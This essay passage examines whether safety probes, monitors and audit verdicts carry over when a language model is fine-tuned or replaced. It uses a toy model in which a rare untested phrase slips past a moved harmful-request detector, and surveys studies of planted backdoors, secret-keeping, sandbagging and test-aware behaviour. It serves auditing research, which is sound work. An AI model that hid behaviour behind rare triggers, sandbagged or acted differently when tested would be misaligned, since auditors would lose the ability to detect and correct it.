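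One likely cause is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If the map accounts for 80% of the variance in the old scores, the repaired scores have about 89% of the old standard deviation, and a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts would now flag about 0.5%. The maps were also fitted on about 1,000 benign prompts, far fewer than the models' several thousand coordinates, so ridge regression shrinks the maps further. A rotation doesn't shrink hidden states, which is consistent with its better results. Whatever the cause, anyone who realigns a probe should reset the threshold afterwards.

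### What to check after an update

The first thing to measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. This takes one pass of stored benign prompts through the new model and no new labels. Shire and Kim found that counting flagged prompts detected 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for the AUROC criteria, and correctly cleared 89% of the other cases. The stored prompts should resemble current traffic, and there should be enough of them to keep the sampling error small. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.14 points.

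A normal false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the probe still recognises harmful prompts, so detection needs its own check. The developer can run the old labelled harmful prompts through the new model and count how many exceed the threshold for each kind of harm the monitor covers. If few do even after resetting the threshold, the probe has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, and the developer can either apply a linear repair or retrain it. After quantisation to 4 or 8 bits, a quick spot check is probably enough, at least for the kinds of monitor that Duan tested.

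A developer with hundreds of monitors can decide which to check first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate the fall in AUROC from facts known before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original quality. When only 30% of the monitors could be checked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simpler baseline. Its advantage was small on a base model that wasn't in its training data, and it doesn't predict threshold failures.

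If a linear repair works, the old probe's score is still close to a linear function of the new hidden state, at least on the prompts tested. This is evidence that fine-tuning did not erase the concept. It doesn't show that the map would transfer a steering vector correctly, or that the whole drift is linear, since Sadeghi and Becker's probes still worked with maps that missed most of the variation.

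The repair also can't show that the model behaves as it did before. A probe for harmful requests responds to what the user asks, and fine-tuning could teach a model to answer those requests while still recognising them as harmful. The repaired probe would then have the same AUROC as before, even though the model no longer refuses the requests.

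## An audit result applied to a model that differs on untested inputs

A developer who has audited model A and then fine-tuned or replaced it would like to apply the audit's conclusions to the new model, B. The usual argument is that A and B gave the same answers on the test inputs. Linear identifiability strengthens this argument for the tested inputs but doesn't support it for any others.

### The theorem on a restricted set of inputs

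The exact theorem, as Nielsen and colleagues state it, requires agreement on every possible input, which nobody can check. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues handles one input at a time, so it also shows what follows from agreement on a smaller set S. For any text x in S and any tokens y and y₀, equal probabilities mean equal log-ratios:

h_B(x) · (u_B(y) − u_B(y₀)) = h_A(x) · (u_A(y) − u_A(y₀))

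Suppose both models have width d. Choose d tokens whose unembedding differences in A are linearly independent, and make those differences the columns of a matrix L_A. The same tokens' differences in B form L_B. The d equations then combine into

h_A(x) = (L_Aᵀ)⁻¹ L_Bᵀ h_B(x)

The matrix on the right contains only unembeddings, so it is the same for every text in S. If A's hidden states on S span the whole space, this matrix is invertible. Its inverse is the transfer map M, and h_B(x) = M h_A(x) for every text in S. The hidden states of as few as d texts can span the space.

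Outside S there is no reason for h_B(x) = M h_A(x) to hold. What happens there is still easy to describe, because agreement on S also settles how the two sets of unembeddings are related, and unembeddings don't depend on the text. For any text x, write

M⁻¹ h_B(x) = h_A(x) + δ(x)

B then gives the probabilities that A would give if the steering vector δ(x) were added to A's final hidden state. This vector is zero on S, but on other texts it can be any vector, and a different one for each text.

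On an input where the two models' outputs match exactly, B's final hidden state is the same as that of a relabelled copy of A, so an auditor can't find a difference between the models by analysing that state. To find one, the auditor would have to look at earlier layers, the weights or new inputs.

Real comparisons are approximate and usually rely on averages. Nielsen and colleagues and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* both define the distance between two models as an average over the input distribution. If the two models' outputs diverge by 10 nats on one input in a million, the average KL divergence rises by only 0.00001 nats. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including such an input.

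### A rare input in two dimensions

Let A be the original toy model, with unembeddings (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (−1, 1) for "perhaps". Let B be the copy with the first coordinate doubled in its hidden states and halved in its unembeddings. Each text is a request, and "yes" means the model complies. A's detector for harmful requests has the weights (−1, 1) and flags any request that scores above 0. Under the probe law, the corresponding weights for B are (−0.5, 1).

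| Request | Hidden state in A | Hidden state in B | Detector score in A | Detector score in B | "Yes" in A | "Yes" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, tested | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Harmless, tested | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | −2 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmful, tested | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Harmful, tested | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Harmful, untested | (2, 3) | (8, 3) | 1 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

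On the four tested requests, doubling the first coordinate maps A's hidden states to B's exactly, so R² is 1. The moved detector reproduces every score, as would any other probe moved from A. The fifth request contains an unusual phrase that no test included. If the same map held there, B's hidden state would be (4, 3). It is (8, 3) instead, so the detector passes the request and B will probably comply. The difference δ is (2, 0), as if somebody had steered A toward "yes" on this one request.

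The tested requests already determine the map, even if it may include an offset, and no linear or affine map fits all five requests. More texts can't fix this, whereas when the paired texts leave some directions uncovered, many maps fit the data and more texts of the right kind would single out the correct one. Suppose the fitting data consisted of 10,000 texts like the tested ones plus the fifth request. The best map would still miss that request by about 4 units, but R² would fall by only about 0.0005, so an auditor would have to look at the largest individual errors to notice the problem.

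A backdoor works in the same way, since the model agrees with its clean version on every test without the trigger.

### What each verdict needs in order to transfer

The verdict "this detector works" is a claim about a probe's scores on some range of inputs. It holds for B if the moved probe still ranks those inputs correctly and the threshold is still right. An auditor can check both with labelled examples. If the detector catches all of 300 harmful prompts drawn at random from one source, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of prompts from that source. The figure doesn't apply to other sources. In the toy example, the detector works on ordinary requests but not on requests with the phrase.

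The verdict "this direction encodes the property" has some support from theory. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. One of these properties concerns a model's answers to a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", appended to a text. If a linear classifier can separate the texts that would get a "yes" from those that would get a "no", using only the model's hidden states for the texts without the question, then a linear classifier can do the same in every other model with the same probabilities. The result doesn't require equal widths or the diversity condition, because it excludes any part of a hidden state that doesn't affect the output.

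If the models agree only on S, this argument needs both the text and the text with the question appended to be in S, because the classifier works on the first and the answer comes from the second. Comparing the models only on ordinary texts is therefore not enough. The definition also relies on the model's own answers. If developers have trained a model to deny a behaviour, it will answer "no" to questions about that behaviour whatever it does elsewhere, so the theorem can't connect a direction to the behaviour itself. Determining whether B uses the direction also requires an intervention in B.

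The verdict "this property is absent" is the weakest of the three, even before anyone transfers it. It covers every input, so one counterexample refutes it, but no finite number of tests can prove it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as an identification problem. In his framework, a hypothesis about a model's alignment specifies how the model acts in every possible interaction, and tests verify it only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of test results. He proves that good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't meet this standard if the model may respond to cues that correlate with being tested. To show that such models exist, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B so that it complied perfectly when prompts explicitly signalled a test but behaved differently when equivalent prompts left the signal implicit.

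That proof shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. If a developer made B by training A briefly on customer-service transcripts, B is unlikely to have a secret political loyalty even before testing, and good test results make it less likely still. The worry is more serious when the auditor doesn't know what B was trained on, or when somebody had a motive to plant a behaviour. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that behavioural tests can find failures and bound what a model does within the tested range.

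Applying A's audit verdict to B can also miss behaviour that only B has. If fine-tuning gave B a loyalty that A never had, A provides no examples of loyal behaviour for fitting a probe or computing a mean difference. The transfer map can be applied only to vectors found in A, so all of them might work perfectly in B while none responds to the new loyalty.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

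Researchers have tested audit tools on models with planted secrets. They took some of the tools from the original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned copies, as with frozen monitors.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Another answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third follows instructions hidden in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, without revealing them. A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange. In some runs the auditor also received information from the secret-keeper's hidden states, either the tokens that the unembeddings score highest at a middle layer or the active features of a sparse autoencoder.

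On ordinary prompts, these readings raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues then took the same readings from the original model, before the secret-keeping training. These didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, except on the Base64 task, because the original model could already decode some Base64. This is close to a direct test of whether a finding that a model has no secret also holds for its fine-tuned copy, since the original model's hidden states on the same text gave no useful sign of the secret the copy had learned.

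The readings helped less when prompts asked for the secret outright. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so its hidden states represent the secret in only some of the replies. They got better results with a behavioural method, in which they wrote the opening of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The auditor then succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the Base64 instructions.

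*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a tool made on A can find something that only B has. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about hidden states inserted into its own early layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles only on the original models' hidden states, then applied them to fine-tuned copies. The oracle identified the secret words of Cywiński and colleagues 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On the Base64 instructions it scored 59% against 52%.

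Another test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies of 100 people. The oracle received hidden states from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, it answered about 14% of questions about that person correctly, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly.

So the oracle can sometimes detect a property that only B has. The original model had no secret word, but it already represented the word "gold", and the oracle had learned to read such representations in general. The oracle would probably do worse when B's new behaviour involves concepts that A represents poorly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. They add that real training changes a model in more ways than their narrow fine-tuning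 did.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues reused sparse autoencoders and activation oracles made for the original Llama-3.3-70B on its fine-tuned versions. They recomputed the steering vectors for every version, because the same pairs of prompts gave different activation differences in each. The reused tools sometimes worked. For example, one planted behaviour was scepticism toward AI regulation when specific laws came up. In the models that were easiest to audit, the investigator agent found it in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. It found it in 15 with either of two tools that used only prompts and completions. In the models trained more strongly against confession, tools that used internals lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. It isn't clear how much of this drop comes from reuse, since Sheshadri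 and colleagues made no autoencoders or oracles for the fine-tuned versions.

Their clearest case of a rare input is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this. The autoencoder and oracle ran on 50 fixed, general prompts, which probably did little to trigger what the model had learned about Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write the user's side of many conversations did help. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

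Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward signal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with planted models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These models imitated weaker ones well enough that the auditors couldn't detect them from their outputs alone. Probes showed promise, but the auditing team didn't trust the results because it had trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating the probes.

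At these success rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a tool finds a planted behaviour 58% of the time, which was the best average in AuditBench, and never reports one that isn't there. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden behaviour, a clean result lowers that only to about 30%. Running the tool again may not lower it much further, because the tool is likely to miss a behaviour that it missed the first time.

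### Checks before relying on an audit of another model

An auditor can narrow the gap considerably by running B on more inputs, and the easiest check is to compare its outputs with A's. The auditor collects many kinds of text, such as code, long documents, several languages, role-play and transcripts of AI agents, along with B's fine-tuning data if the developer will share it. The auditor then computes the KL divergence between A and B for each text and reads the texts with the largest values. The untested request in the toy example has a divergence of 0.60 nats and would rank first, although it would add only 0.00006 nats to the average over 10,000 texts.

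Texts written by B are also useful, since they can reflect training data that the auditor hasn't seen. The invented Anthropic users came from this kind of sampling. The auditor can generate several thousand such openings, run them through both models and add them to the list.

If two models don't seriously disagree on any of 10,000 random inputs, then with 95% confidence they would seriously disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source. For a model that handles ten million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 serious disagreements a day.

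To check the transfer map, the auditor fits it on half of the paired texts, then measures how far B's hidden state is from the one the map predicts on each remaining text. At the final layer this mostly repeats the comparison of outputs, because δ(x) is zero exactly when the outputs agree. The check is worth running at several middle layers, where B may process a text differently even though its next token is the same. It works best on a fine-tuned copy, because maps between separately trained models leave large errors on most texts, especially those about the concept of interest, which makes an unusual error hard to see.

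A large error can also mean that the fitting texts missed a direction. To check, one can gather a few dozen texts similar to the suspicious one, add half of them to the fitting data and measure the error on the other half. If the error stays large, the models probably differ on these texts in a way that no linear map captures. If it disappears, the original map was incomplete, but the models may still behave differently on these texts. A linear map can absorb a change in behaviour if the texts share a direction in A that no other text uses, so the outputs still need to be compared.

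Differences between two models' hidden states can suggest which inputs to test. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, on the same harmless prompts. The fine-tuning had taught the models to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, which corresponds to naming the right subject. An auditor who learned that B had been trained on financial advice could then write test prompts about money.

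If the verdict is that B lacks a dangerous capability, the auditor can check by trying to elicit the capability through training. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct demonstration from the same task restored every underperforming model to full performance. A jump in scores was less reliable as evidence of deliberate underperformance, because honest models may also improve with training.

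The most valuable check for a moved detector, as for a monitor after an update, is to run labelled harmful prompts through B, perhaps 30 for each kind of harm. If the detector catches all 30, its miss rate for that kind is probably below 10%, so this check is enough to expose a detector that has stopped working. The labels can also be used to repair the detector. In the toy example, one labelled request with the unusual phrase is enough to show that the moved weights (−0.5, 1) are wrong for B, and that the weights (0, 1) with a threshold of 1.5 classify all five requests correctly. Retraining on B without that request would not have helped, because the mean difference of B's four tested requests is proportional to (−2, 1), and this direction scores the fifth request lower than either harmless one.
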